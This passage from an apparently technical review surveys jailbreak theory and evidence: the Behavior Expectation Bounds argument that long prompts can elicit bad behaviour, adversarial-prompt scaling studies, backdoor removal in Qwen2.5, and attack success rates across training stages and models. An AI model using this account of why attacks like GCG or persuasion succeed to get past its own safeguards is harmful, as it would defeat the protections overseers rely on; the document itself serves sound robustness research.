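| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the text that the tokenizer was built from, which probably explains much of the difference. The counts are minimums, because the method leaves out tokens that no text can produce and tokens for incomplete characters, and it tests only 2% of the vocabulary. On OLMo, testing everything raised the count only from 175 to 191. But for Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the tokens tested were under-trained, so there may be many more in the untested 98%.

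Failing to repeat a token on request is a mistake that makes a model harder to steer, but it is too rare to affect the training loss much. GPT-2 shows that this failure can occur even when the geometry of the output layer allows the token to be ranked first. Grivas and colleagues proved that a suitable context vector could put any of GPT-2's tokens first, yet the model gives dozens of them a probability below 1% when a prompt asks for them.

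### Could such tokens explain the failed searches?

Under-trained tokens could account for some of the 330 targets that the search on Falcon-7b missed, but probably not many. Land and Bartolo did not test Falcon. If the usual 0.1% to 1% of its vocabulary were under-trained, a uniform random sample of 616 targets would contain about one to six such tokens. At the rate found for Qwen1.5 32B, the sample would contain about ten. Even at three times that rate, it would contain about thirty, and most of the failures would still need another explanation. Tokens that can never rank first are an even less likely cause, because Grivas and colleagues found none in the language models they tested.

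Ordinary rare tokens might matter more. In OLMo, the traces that Land and Bartolo look for vary with how often a token occurs in training, from the rarest tokens to the most common, and they also predict the highest probability that the token reaches on the test prompts. Most tokens in a large vocabulary are fairly rare, so a uniform random sample consists mainly of tokens that the model has rarely been trained to produce. The 75 most likely tokens after a passage, which the search reached far more often, are mostly common.

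Word fragments are another possible cause. Very few words can sensibly come right before a fragment such as "ysics", and a prompt placed before x cannot change x's last word.

None of these papers tests these explanations. Falcon's parameters are public, so researchers could measure the same traces for all 616 targets and compare those the search reached with those it missed. If the missed targets were no rarer than the others, the more likely causes would be a search that stopped too early or limits elsewhere in the model.

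## The argument that a long enough prompt brings out any behaviour

The counting argument limits which exact strings a prompt can force, but people who attack a chatbot rarely need an exact string. Someone trying to make it insulting will accept many different insults. Wolf, Wies and colleagues prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) that, under certain assumptions, for any behaviour the model has some chance of showing, there is a prompt that brings it out, and they calculate how long that prompt has to be.

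### Two components and five premises

Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives each sentence a score for a behaviour such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the sentence it writes next. The theorem rests on five premises:

1. The model q is a mixture of two distributions over whole texts, a bad one B and a good one G. For any text u, q(u) = α × B(u) + (1 − α) × G(u).
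2. The weight of the bad component, α, is above zero.
3. Text can tell the components apart. In text drawn from B, the logarithm of B's probability divided by G's grows by more than β nats per sentence on average.
4. The model updates the two weights by Bayes' rule as it reads a prompt.
5. B stays bad whatever the prompt. After every possible prompt, its average score is at or below some fixed negative number.

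The fourth premise follows from the first. By the chain rule, the probability of a continuation given a prompt is the probability of the prompt and continuation together, divided by the probability of the prompt. If q is a mixture over whole texts, this calculation is the same as Bayes' rule.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues justify the mixture by noting that the training data comes from many sources, some toxic and some polite. A model that matches the statistics of all the data is a weighted sum of distributions for the separate sources, and sorting the sources into two groups gives B and G. There are countless ways to split any distribution into two, but it is much harder to find a split that also satisfies the third and fifth premises.

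### How long the prompt has to be

After a prompt u, the odds that the model is continuing as B instead of G are:

odds = (α / (1 − α)) × (B(u) / G(u))

An attacker can build u from sentences typical of B. Over n such sentences, the logarithm of B(u)/G(u) averages more than βn. At least one prompt must do as well as the average, so some prompt of n sentences gives:

log odds ≥ ln(α / (1 − α)) + βn

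If α is 10⁻⁶, the log odds start at −13.8. With β = 1, 14 sentences raise them just past zero, the point of even odds, and 19 raise the weight of B above 99%. The table shows how many sentences guarantee each level.

| Starting weight α | Even odds, β = 1 | 99%, β = 1 | Even odds, β = 5 | 99%, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 7 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 14 | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| 10⁻¹² | 28 | 33 | 6 | 7 |

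Once B has 99% of the weight, the model's average score is within 0.02 of B's, because G has only 1% of the weight and scores differ by at most 2. Under the fifth premise, B's score is still negative, so the model now behaves badly. In the published theorem, the prompt length is (ln(1/α) + ln(1/t) + ln 4)/β sentences, where t is how close the model's score has to come to B's. For t = 0.02, this gives 20 sentences, one more than the direct calculation.

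The prompt length needed for even odds depends on the bad component's starting weight, α, only through its logarithm. Each sentence multiplies the odds by a constant factor, so at β = 1 an attacker can undo a thousandfold cut in α with seven more sentences. Safety training that made the bad component a million times rarer, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², would only double the prompt length needed. Limiting prompt length would help, but if users could write 100 sentences at the same β, α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to rule out even odds.

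The training loss does not help detect a component this small. The mixture's loss exceeds that of G alone by at most −ln(1 − α) nats per text, which is about 10⁻⁶ nats when α is 10⁻⁶. This is the same argument as the one about models mixed with noise, but with the proportions reversed.

The theorem shows only that at least one such prompt exists. To show that most text drawn from B works, Wolf, Wies and colleagues add a premise that limits how much the evidence varies between texts. The prompt length needed for the guarantee is then at least twice that in the theorem.

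### Protective prompts, conversations and repeated sampling

Developers often put their own instructions before the user's text. In the theory, a protective prompt of this kind is evidence for G, and the attacker has to outweigh it with evidence for B. The extra text the attacker needs is roughly proportional to the length of the protective prompt. With values that Wolf, Wies and colleagues estimated from real models, ten protective sentences would add about 20 sentences to the length of attack that is guaranteed to work nine times in ten.

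The model's own replies can have the same effect. If a user opens with a blunt request and the model refuses, the refusal becomes part of the context and makes G more likely. The guarantee therefore requires more hostile text in total for a conversation than for a single prompt.

A developer can also generate n replies and show the user only the best-behaved one. An attack then succeeds only if all n replies are bad, so the attacker's prompt has to be (ln n)/β sentences longer. At β = 1, choosing from a thousand replies adds about seven sentences, the same as dividing α by a thousand. The 2023 version of the paper has the results on protective prompts and conversations but not this one.

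### A test on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract a bad component from a real network, so Wolf, Wies and colleagues approximated one by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B chat on statements that express the bad side of a trait, such as being disagreeable. They then prompted the original chat model with sentences that the fine-tuned model wrote.

The original model's predictions moved towards the stand-in's over the first three sentences. A line fitted to this change implied even odds after about three sentences, and the model's behaviour score fell below zero at a similar length. A protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The replies were either disagreeable or worded to avoid being so, as one would expect from a mixture.

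These results fit the theorem, but they would also fit a model that imitates the last few sentences it has read and has no lasting component. The stand-in was a separately trained model, which the researchers acknowledge is not a true part of the original. They estimated that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30, which would put α between about 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁸, but these figures assume that the mixture exists.

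They also ran the test on a Llama 2 model without chat training and estimated a β one-fifth as large. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer, may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. The first effect would lengthen the prompt needed to bring out bad behaviour, and the second would shorten it. If training cut α from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ but raised β from 1 to 5, the prompt needed for even odds would shrink from 4.6 sentences to 3.7.

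### Models that escape the theorem

The conclusion depends mostly on the first and fifth premises. If part of a model is permanently bad and text can reveal that part, it is not surprising that enough of that text brings it out. Which models have such a part is still an open question.

An apparent counterexample is a model whose first sentence is rude 20% of the time and whose later sentences are always polite. This model can be described as a mixture of two components, one that is polite throughout and one that starts rudely and then turns polite in a recognisably different style. The two can be told apart immediately from their text, and the second is rude when it has no prompt. Yet no prompt can make the model rude, because any prompt takes the place of the first sentence and the model is always polite after that.

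This does not refute the theorem, because the second component breaks the fifth premise. The definition requires B's average score to stay at or below a fixed ceiling after every prompt, so B has to be bad after all prompts, not just one.

The argument does not apply to a model that ignores its prompt. Suppose a model makes each sentence bad with probability 0.01, independently of everything before it. Bad sentences are always possible and easy to recognise, but no prompt makes them more likely. The mixture is over whole texts, so if a component that was bad in every sentence had weight α, the model would give ten bad sentences in a row a probability of at least α. It gives them 10⁻²⁰, and the probability keeps falling as more bad sentences are added, so α must be zero, not 0.01.

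The argument also fails for models that can switch character partway through a text. A hidden Markov model, for example, has a hidden state that can change at each step and determines what the model is likely to write. Suppose the state is either "bad" or "good", and a bad state turns good with probability r before the next sentence, while the reverse change is rare. Even if the prompt makes it certain that the current state is bad, the next sentence is bad with probability only 1 − r. The model has no permanently bad component, because a text that starts in the bad state will eventually leave it.

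How much safety this provides depends on r. If r is 0.9, no prompt can make the next sentence bad more than 10% of the time. If r is 0.05, a prompt can still make it bad 95% of the time, even though the theorem does not apply.

### Separating what a prompt asks from how it asks

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the model is a mixture of characters. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, which is the wording around it, such as "Tell me how to". The attacker keeps a harmful concept and changes only the query. Their theory also treats whole responses as outputs, whereas the theorem above concerns one sentence at a time.

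The main assumption is that the concept alone determines which responses are possible, and the query affects only how probable each one is. Taken literally, this assumption is of little use for a language model, because softmax gives every string a nonzero probability. It makes more sense if the sampling program discards very unlikely tokens, as many do.

Their first result concerns pretraining. Let h be the share of training prompts with harmful concepts, and measure the model's error on a prompt by the largest gap in probability between the model and the true distribution, over all sets of responses. Then, with high probability:

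average error on harmful prompts ≤ (average error on training prompts + ϱ) / h

The term ϱ accounts for the limited number of training prompts and shrinks as that number grows. The division by h is the same step as in Saunshi and colleagues' bound for classification tasks. If the numerator is 0.001 and one prompt in a hundred is harmful, the average error on harmful prompts is at most 0.1. A harmful concept is defined as one that mostly gets harmful responses in the true distribution, so a model this accurate will also mostly respond harmfully. A low loss is therefore evidence that a pretrained model will respond harmfully to direct requests of the kind found in its training text.

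The second result applies to models that have had safety training. Su and colleagues assume that this training makes harmful responses less probable without removing them. They cite experiments in which changing only the sampling settings produced varied harmful responses from such models. A model counts as jailbroken if some wording raises the total probability of harmful responses to a threshold t. The threshold can be small, since an attacker can expect one harmful response in about 1/t tries.

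Suppose that there are m possible responses and that new wording can move their probabilities a distance d towards the harmful region. The chance that a jailbreak exists is then at least:

1 − C × (1 − Φ(a + d√(m − 1)))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The number a grows with the share of the m responses that are harmful. C measures how tightly training concentrates its outcomes in the safest region, compared with choosing the m probabilities uniformly at random. The chance is taken over the models that training might produce, and does not depend on how many attempts an attacker makes.

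A numerical example shows how much depends on C. If there are 1,001 responses, 101 of them harmful, with t = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the approximate formula for a gives zero, and Φ(0.05 × √1000) is 0.943.

| C | Guaranteed chance that a jailbreak exists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 18 or more | None |

C can easily be enormous in a space with this many dimensions. If training spread its outcomes evenly over a region half as wide in each of the 1,000 directions, their density there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the uniform density. When m is much larger, the normal term becomes tiny, but C can grow at least as fast as that term shrinks. The paper claims that jailbreaks are unavoidable, but the theorem supports this only if safety training leaves the probabilities widely scattered, and nobody has measured this for a real model.

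The distance d stands for the attacker's ability to change the output by rewording. It is another assumption, since the theory doesn't derive it from anything about the network. In the argument by Wolf, Wies and colleagues, Bayes' rule has the same role because it determines how far each sentence moves the model.

### A different reference for reinforcement learning

Su and colleagues use the theory to criticise a common training objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, so that it stays fluent and useful. For a prompt x, the objective is:

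average reward − b × KL(new model after x ‖ earlier model after x)

The number b sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the earlier model's probability for each response by e^(reward/b) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A low reward makes a harmful response rarer, but cannot bring its probability to zero if the earlier model gave it a nonzero probability.

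E-RLHF changes RLHF only for harmful prompts. The new model still gets the original prompt, but the earlier model gets a safer version, for example one with an added request to follow ethical standards. Training then pulls the new model towards the earlier model's safe responses. E-RLHF needs no extra preference data and doesn't make training more expensive.

The researchers tested it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. They attacked each model with eleven methods on two sets of harmful requests, and measured helpfulness with MT-Bench.

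| Training | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.9 |
| DPO with the safer reference | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.7 |

The safer reference lowered the attack success rate in 20 of the 22 comparisons with ordinary DPO and left it unchanged in the other two. When the researchers added the safety request to harmless prompts as well, safety got worse. The method looks useful, but more than a third of attacks on HarmBench still succeeded. Training a model towards safe responses would probably help even if the theorem's assumptions were false, so the experiment is little evidence of whether they hold.

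### Do real models behave like mixtures?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the best-known case for treating a chatbot as one of many possible characters. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

In some of their evidence, training resembles Bayesian updating. Models that developers fine-tune to write insecure code can also start to express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if the training examples are evidence about the kind of character who would write such code. The broader change does not occur when a user explicitly asks for insecure code in the same examples, because following a request is little evidence of a character's motives. There is also evidence inside the networks, where some features are active when people in the training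 text are sarcastic or secretive. Researchers can make the Assistant behave that way by activating these features artificially.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely characters explain a chatbot's behaviour. Most of this evidence also comes from changing a model's parameters or activations, whereas the theorem is about prompts. And a character differs from a permanently bad component, since villains in fiction can reform and a deceitful character may be polite for pages at a time. While it is polite, its text hardly differs from a good character's, so β is close to zero.

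Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) tested the updating more directly in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, using small experiments with prompts unlike the training data. They found that transformers settled on a single component of a mixture less readily than Bayesian inference would. They compare this to tempered inference, which gives each piece of evidence less weight than Bayes' rule does.

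With tempering alone, the theorem's conclusion would still hold, but the prompt would have to be longer. If each sentence counted for half as much, the example with α = 10⁻⁶ and β = 1 would need 28 sentences instead of 14 for even odds, and 37 instead of 19 for 99%. The model would be protected only if the evidence stopped accumulating at some point, for instance because the model gave little weight to distant sentences.

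There is also evidence that transformers can track a changing state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) reports that transformers trained on text from a hidden Markov model encoded a belief state in their activations, meaning the probabilities of the possible hidden states given the text so far. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that pre-trained language models can also model such data from examples in a prompt. These results support the idea that models update on evidence, but they weaken the case for permanent components, because a model that can track changes of state can also assign probability to a bad character turning good.

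The two ideas are compatible. Dalal and Misra (2024) describe Xie and colleagues' theory of in-context learning as inference in a mixture of hidden Markov models. In such a mixture, some properties of a text are fixed from the start and others change as it goes on. A prompt could then bring out a lasting bad trait, as the theorem describes, but might affect a mood only briefly.

Prompts with no apparent meaning are the hardest to explain as evidence for a character. If a four-token string raises an output's probability from 10⁻⁸ to 0.5, and the output comes from a component that nearly always produces it, the string must provide about 18 nats of evidence for that component, or 4.6 nats per token. One could define a component as whatever follows such strings, but this would explain the result only after the fact. The random token splits that made OLMo-2-7B comply with harmful requests pose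 a similar problem, since they left the wording unchanged and did not suggest a malicious speaker.

Ujváry and colleagues found a related gap in the theory. When a prompt has zero probability under every component, Bayes' rule gives no answer because it requires dividing by zero. Their transformers could still respond sensibly to such prompts by combining rules they had learned separately. They conclude that no form of Bayesian inference based only on the training data can explain this.

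## Whether lower loss or greater size brings robustness

Models with lower losses may tend to resist adversarial prompts better, and so may larger models, which usually reach lower losses on the same data. But neither low loss nor large size guarantees much about any single prompt. Researchers have studied the link between loss and performance most closely on ordinary tasks, and even there the link is loose.

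### Loss and coverage on ordinary tasks

Many ways of improving a model after pretraining rely on it producing a good response now and then. The simplest is Best-of-N, which keeps the best of N responses according to some test, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This works only if good responses are not too rare. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how often the model makes a response from the data far too unlikely. With the prompt x drawn from a fixed distribution and the response y from the data:

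Cov_N = probability that p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N

Lower values are better. If a response has a probability of 10% in the data and 0.1% under the model, the ratio is 100, so the model misses it at N = 50 but covers it at N = 200.

The average logarithm of this ratio is the KL divergence, here for whole responses instead of single tokens. The coverage profile gives the full distribution of the same quantity, including the tail. A low average limits the tail:

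Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

With a KL divergence of 2 nats and N = e¹¹ (about 60,000), the bound is 2/10, or 0.2, so at most a fifth of responses are at least N times less likely under the model than in the data. The bound is nearly useless for long responses. An excess loss of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens, and N would then have to be about 10¹⁰⁹ to keep the bound at 0.2.

Chen and colleagues tested how loss and coverage behave by training small transformers to find routes through graphs. Each graph had several valid routes, and a rule determined which one the training data used. In one experiment, 90% of the graphs followed one rule and 10% the opposite rule, and it was too hard for the model to work out which rule applied. As training continued, the KL divergence kept falling, but coverage first improved and then got worse, because the model stopped following the less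 common rule.

A simplified version with two possible routes shows how this can happen.

| | Model gives each route 50% | Model gives the common route 90% |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Correct route in one try | 50% | 82% |
| Correct route within eight tries | 99.6% | 95.7% |
| Cov_N at N = 8 | 0 | 0.1 |

The second model has the lower loss and does better with a single try, but the first does better with eight tries. In the real experiment, loss and coverage predicted Best-of-N success about equally well for small N, and coverage predicted it better for large N.

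Another experiment varied the length of the routes, using graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, while coverage stayed the same. About 5% of the graphs followed a rule that the model could not learn, and the model had to guess more times on the longer ones. Each guess adds to the KL divergence, but coverage counts a missed response once, however badly the model missed it.

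### Why training still favours good coverage

Although loss and coverage can diverge, minimising the loss tends to produce good coverage. If a model makes a training response N times less likely than the true distribution does, its loss on that response is ln N nats higher. A model that did this often would need a lower loss than the true distribution on other responses to compensate, but on a large sample from the true distribution, no model is likely to achieve a much lower loss than that distribution. Minimising the loss therefore rules out models that make many responses far too unlikely.

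Chen and colleagues use this to derive a bound on coverage that does not depend directly on response length. They assume that some model training could produce matches the true distribution, and that training finds the model with the lowest loss. For a simplified kind of language model, they prove that a basic training algorithm can still give worse coverage on longer responses, and that rescaling its updates removes the problem.

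Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is infinite. Suppose an event has a probability of one in 1,000 and the training set has 500 examples. The event has a 61% chance of never appearing in the training set. If it doesn't appear, a model that estimates probabilities by counting will give it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the model misses only 0.1% of outcomes.

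### What coverage leaves out

Coverage, like the loss, is an average over prompts, so it has the same weakness when an adversary chooses the prompt. Chen and colleagues assume that the prompts are the same in pretraining and later use. They note that dropping this assumption would add a factor for the mismatch, which would play the same role as 1/γ in Saunshi and colleagues' bound for classification tasks.

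Coverage also counts only responses that the model makes too unlikely, whereas an attacker looks for responses that it makes too likely. A model could give a harmful response half the time after every prompt and otherwise match the data, which never contain that response. The ratio would be 2 for every response in the data, so Cov_N would be zero for any N above 2, although the loss would still rise by 0.69 nats per response. Researchers have to test a model on adversarial prompts to find out how it responds to them.

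### Size without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They fine-tuned the models on six classification tasks, then ran automated searches for tokens that would turn a correct answer into a wrong one when added to the input. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the search changed, so it excludes questions the model got wrong without an attack.

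The strongest search, GCG, uses the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the answer. Against Pythia, the effect of size depended on the task:

- **IMDB** (is a film review positive?): the search succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest.
- **Spam** (is an email spam?): the success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million.
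- **WordLength** (which of two words is longer?): size made no clear difference to robustness, although accuracy without an attack was 88% for the smallest model and 96% for the largest.

The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed. Larger models seemed more robust on IMDB and when judging which of two conversations was more harmless, but not on Spam. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) similarly reports no clear pattern with size for reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. Of three models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences into the text succeeded more often against larger models.

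Size did help consistently on Howe and colleagues' seventh task, in which chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful questions. These models had already received safety training, and the researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each safety example.

The attacker's effort had a more regular effect than size. If s is the success rate and C the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow:

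s / (1 − s) = b × Cᵃ

The constants a and b depend on the model and task. If a were 0.5, using four times as much compute would double the odds of success, which could raise the probability from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5.5. We can therefore learn little about a model from a success rate without knowing how much compute it took.

### Training on attacks

With adversarial training, the average loss also covers contexts that ordinary data leave out. In each round, Howe and colleagues searched for inputs that fooled the current model, added 200 of them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from both the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

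Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more total compute because each example takes more to process. Those that started out more robust kept their advantage but did not increase it.

The protection carried over best to attacks similar to those in training, which always added tokens at the end of the input. It also worked against a weaker search that added tokens in the same place. When the tokens came 90% of the way through the input, larger models kept most of their protection, while some smaller ones stopped improving. When the tokens came first, no model was reliably protected. Consistency training on token splits had a similar limit when researchers tested it against suffix attacks.

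A hidden trigger is even harder to defend against, because the defender does not know which contexts to include in safety training. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, planted a backdoor, a trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour, in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In safety training, 128 to 256 examples containing the trigger were enough to remove the backdoor, but training without the trigger left it in place at four of the five model sizes.

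### The balance between attack and defence

Howe and colleagues also compared the compute used for adversarial training with the compute an attacker then needed for a 2% success rate on a single input. For every Pythia model they studied on the Spam task, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If model size stays fixed and both sides keep doubling their compute, the attacker gains on the defender.

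Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, large enough models will eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from classifiers with one kind of defence. They also compare the compute for training a model once with the compute for attacking one input, so an attacker who needs many successes would use more.

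Canale reanalysed these data and found that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). At that rate, a model 1,000 times larger would need about 63 times as much compute for its defence. Its pretraining would take 1,000 times as much compute, because every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text, so the ratio of defence compute to pretraining compute would fall by a factor of about 16.

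That is encouraging, but the training schedule varied with model size, and the estimate applies only to this kind of classifier. Canale also proves that if the total burden is a sum of several power laws, a curve fitted to small models will underestimate the burden on large ones.

Measuring an attack's difficulty by the compute it needs can also make larger models look safer than they are. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk Under Pressure* that GCG needed about 20 times as much compute to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests against Qwen2.5-7B as against the 0.5B version. But the larger model is 14 times the size, and each step on it takes roughly 14 times as much compute, which accounts for most of the increase. Within ten steps, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests against the small model and 73% against the large one. Wrapping requests in ready-made templates worked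 almost equally well on both, succeeding on 99% against the small model and 94% against the large one.

### Separating loss from size

Model size is a reasonable proxy for loss in Howe and colleagues' study, because Pythia models of all sizes trained on the same 300 billion tokens and larger models generally predict such text better. The Spam and WordLength results therefore suggest that lower loss need not bring more robustness. But loss and size vary together in these models, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. No published study seems to have measured how resistance to adversarial prompts changes with pretraining loss when size and later training are held fixed.

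The amount of training data is one indirect measure of loss, because more data usually means a lower loss. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), models with more training data resisted simple attacks better. For two more advanced attacks, the correlations between the amount of data and attack success were close to zero (+0.14 and +0.15), with attacks succeeding slightly more often on models with more data. The models also differed in other ways, including how their developers trained them after pretraining.

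*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares models that should have nearly equal losses. The researchers started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters, produced by three pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of training data. The runs on a collection differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They then measured how closely the success rates of individual prompts agreed between models.

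| What two models have in common | Average correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Same data, different run | 0.811 |
| Different data and different run | 0.779 |

Switching to a different run had a much larger effect than also switching to different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Even repeating a run with the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because small differences in hardware arithmetic build up during training.

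The average loss can hardly predict which prompts will succeed if different prompts succeed against models from nearly identical training runs. It might still help predict how often attacks succeed overall. The choice of data accounted for about 49% of the variation in that rate between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares are very uncertain, with an interval from 12% to 70% for the data. The automatic judge also mistook many refusals for compliance, although human labels for four of the models confirmed that models from the same run had more similar results.

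### Which stage of training brings robustness

Safety training explains much more of a model's resistance than pretraining alone. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at four stages of training. The table lists the stages in order and shows how often each attack succeeded within ten steps. Supervised fine-tuning is another name for instruction tuning. In the rewriting attack, a second language model revises the request after each failure.

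| Stage | GCG | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought all of the improvement, and the later stages undid much of it. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewarding correct answers may have weakened the model's refusals. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* similarly reports that direct harmful requests to a 2-billion-parameter model succeeded 27% less often after supervised fine-tuning than after preference training.

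Reinforcement learning aimed at safety had mixed effects. On Qwen3-4B, it reduced the rewriting attack's success rate from 98% to 75% and barely changed that of template attacks, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that this training used adversarial prompts in natural language, whereas GCG often finds strings unlike anything in the training data.

Developers can also intervene during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that the timing of safety data made no noticeable difference to GCG's success under standard decoding. Timing did matter with SafeBeam, a decoding method that worked better when the interventions began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. Another option is to change the training objective. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025), some models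 trained with a modified objective had a much lower attack success rate than the baseline.

### Whether newer models are harder to attack

Newer models generally resist standard attacks better than older ones. This may be because developers train on public benchmarks, so *SoK* (2026) tested models on new harmful requests that overlap little with HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. On these requests, the newer models' advantage shrank only from 40.2% to 36.0%. Fine-tuning two older models on HarmBench made them more robust, but attacks using HarmBench requests still succeeded 32.1% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the best newer models.

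Advanced attacks still succeeded about 53% to 80% of the time against the most robust models in that comparison. These included o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers three more recent Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Simple disguises for a request almost never worked. The table shows results for two stronger attacks: a search that adapts to the model's responses, and a single persuasive message. The last two columns count only prompts that the model answered.

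| Model, oldest first | Both attacks together | Adaptive search | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 12.1% | 9.5% |

The search worked about equally well on all three models, so most of the difference between them came from persuasion. Persuasion succeeded nearly 14 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, even though Fable 5.1 is the direct successor.

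## Estimating rare behaviour before it appears

Researchers can try to measure the probability of a rare behaviour directly instead of inferring it from the loss. The simplest way is to run the model many times and count how often the behaviour occurs, but a behaviour much rarer than one in the number of runs will probably not appear at all. Several methods estimate such probabilities with far fewer runs than counting would need.

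### Low probability estimation

Wu and Hilton call this problem low probability estimation. They choose a distribution D over inputs and a target token t, and ask how often the model ranks t first:

P(t) = probability, for an input x drawn from D, that the model's top token after x is t

Decoding is greedy, so all the randomness comes from the input. The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, unconnected English words, and Python tokens ending in a colon. For each distribution, the targets were 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured by running the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. The methods being tested were limited to the computation of about 65,000 runs. In that many random inputs, even a target with probability 10⁻⁵ would appear less than once on average.

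One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution D′ that makes the target more common, then corrects for the change:

P(t) = average, over x drawn from D′, of (1 if t ranks first, otherwise 0) × D(x)/D′(x)

Suppose t ranks first only when three positions each hold a particular token, and each of these tokens has probability 0.01 under D. P(t) is then 10⁻⁶. If D′ raises each probability to 0.5, one input in eight produces t. Each of those inputs has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁶, so the average over all inputs is again 10⁻⁶. A few hundred inputs from D′ give a fair estimate, while ordinary sampling would need millions.

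A good D′ is hard to find. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, describes two methods. The first chooses the token at each position independently. It uses gradients to estimate how much each token at each position raises t's score on average, and gives the tokens that raise it a higher probability. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs that give t a high score, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. It adapts its steps from GCG, the gradient-guided attack that Howe and colleagues used.

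The other family, activation extrapolation, doesn't look for inputs that produce t. It runs the model on ordinary inputs and extends the pattern in its internal values to cases that the sample does not contain. A simple version records how far t's score falls below the top score, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and calculates how often the gap would close. The better version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), has four steps:

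1. Run the model on n inputs and record the final context vector for each.
2. Rescale the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally.
3. Split each vector into a part along a direction that favours t and a remainder.
4. Combine every part from one input with every remainder from another, and calculate the share of these n² artificial vectors that would rank t first.

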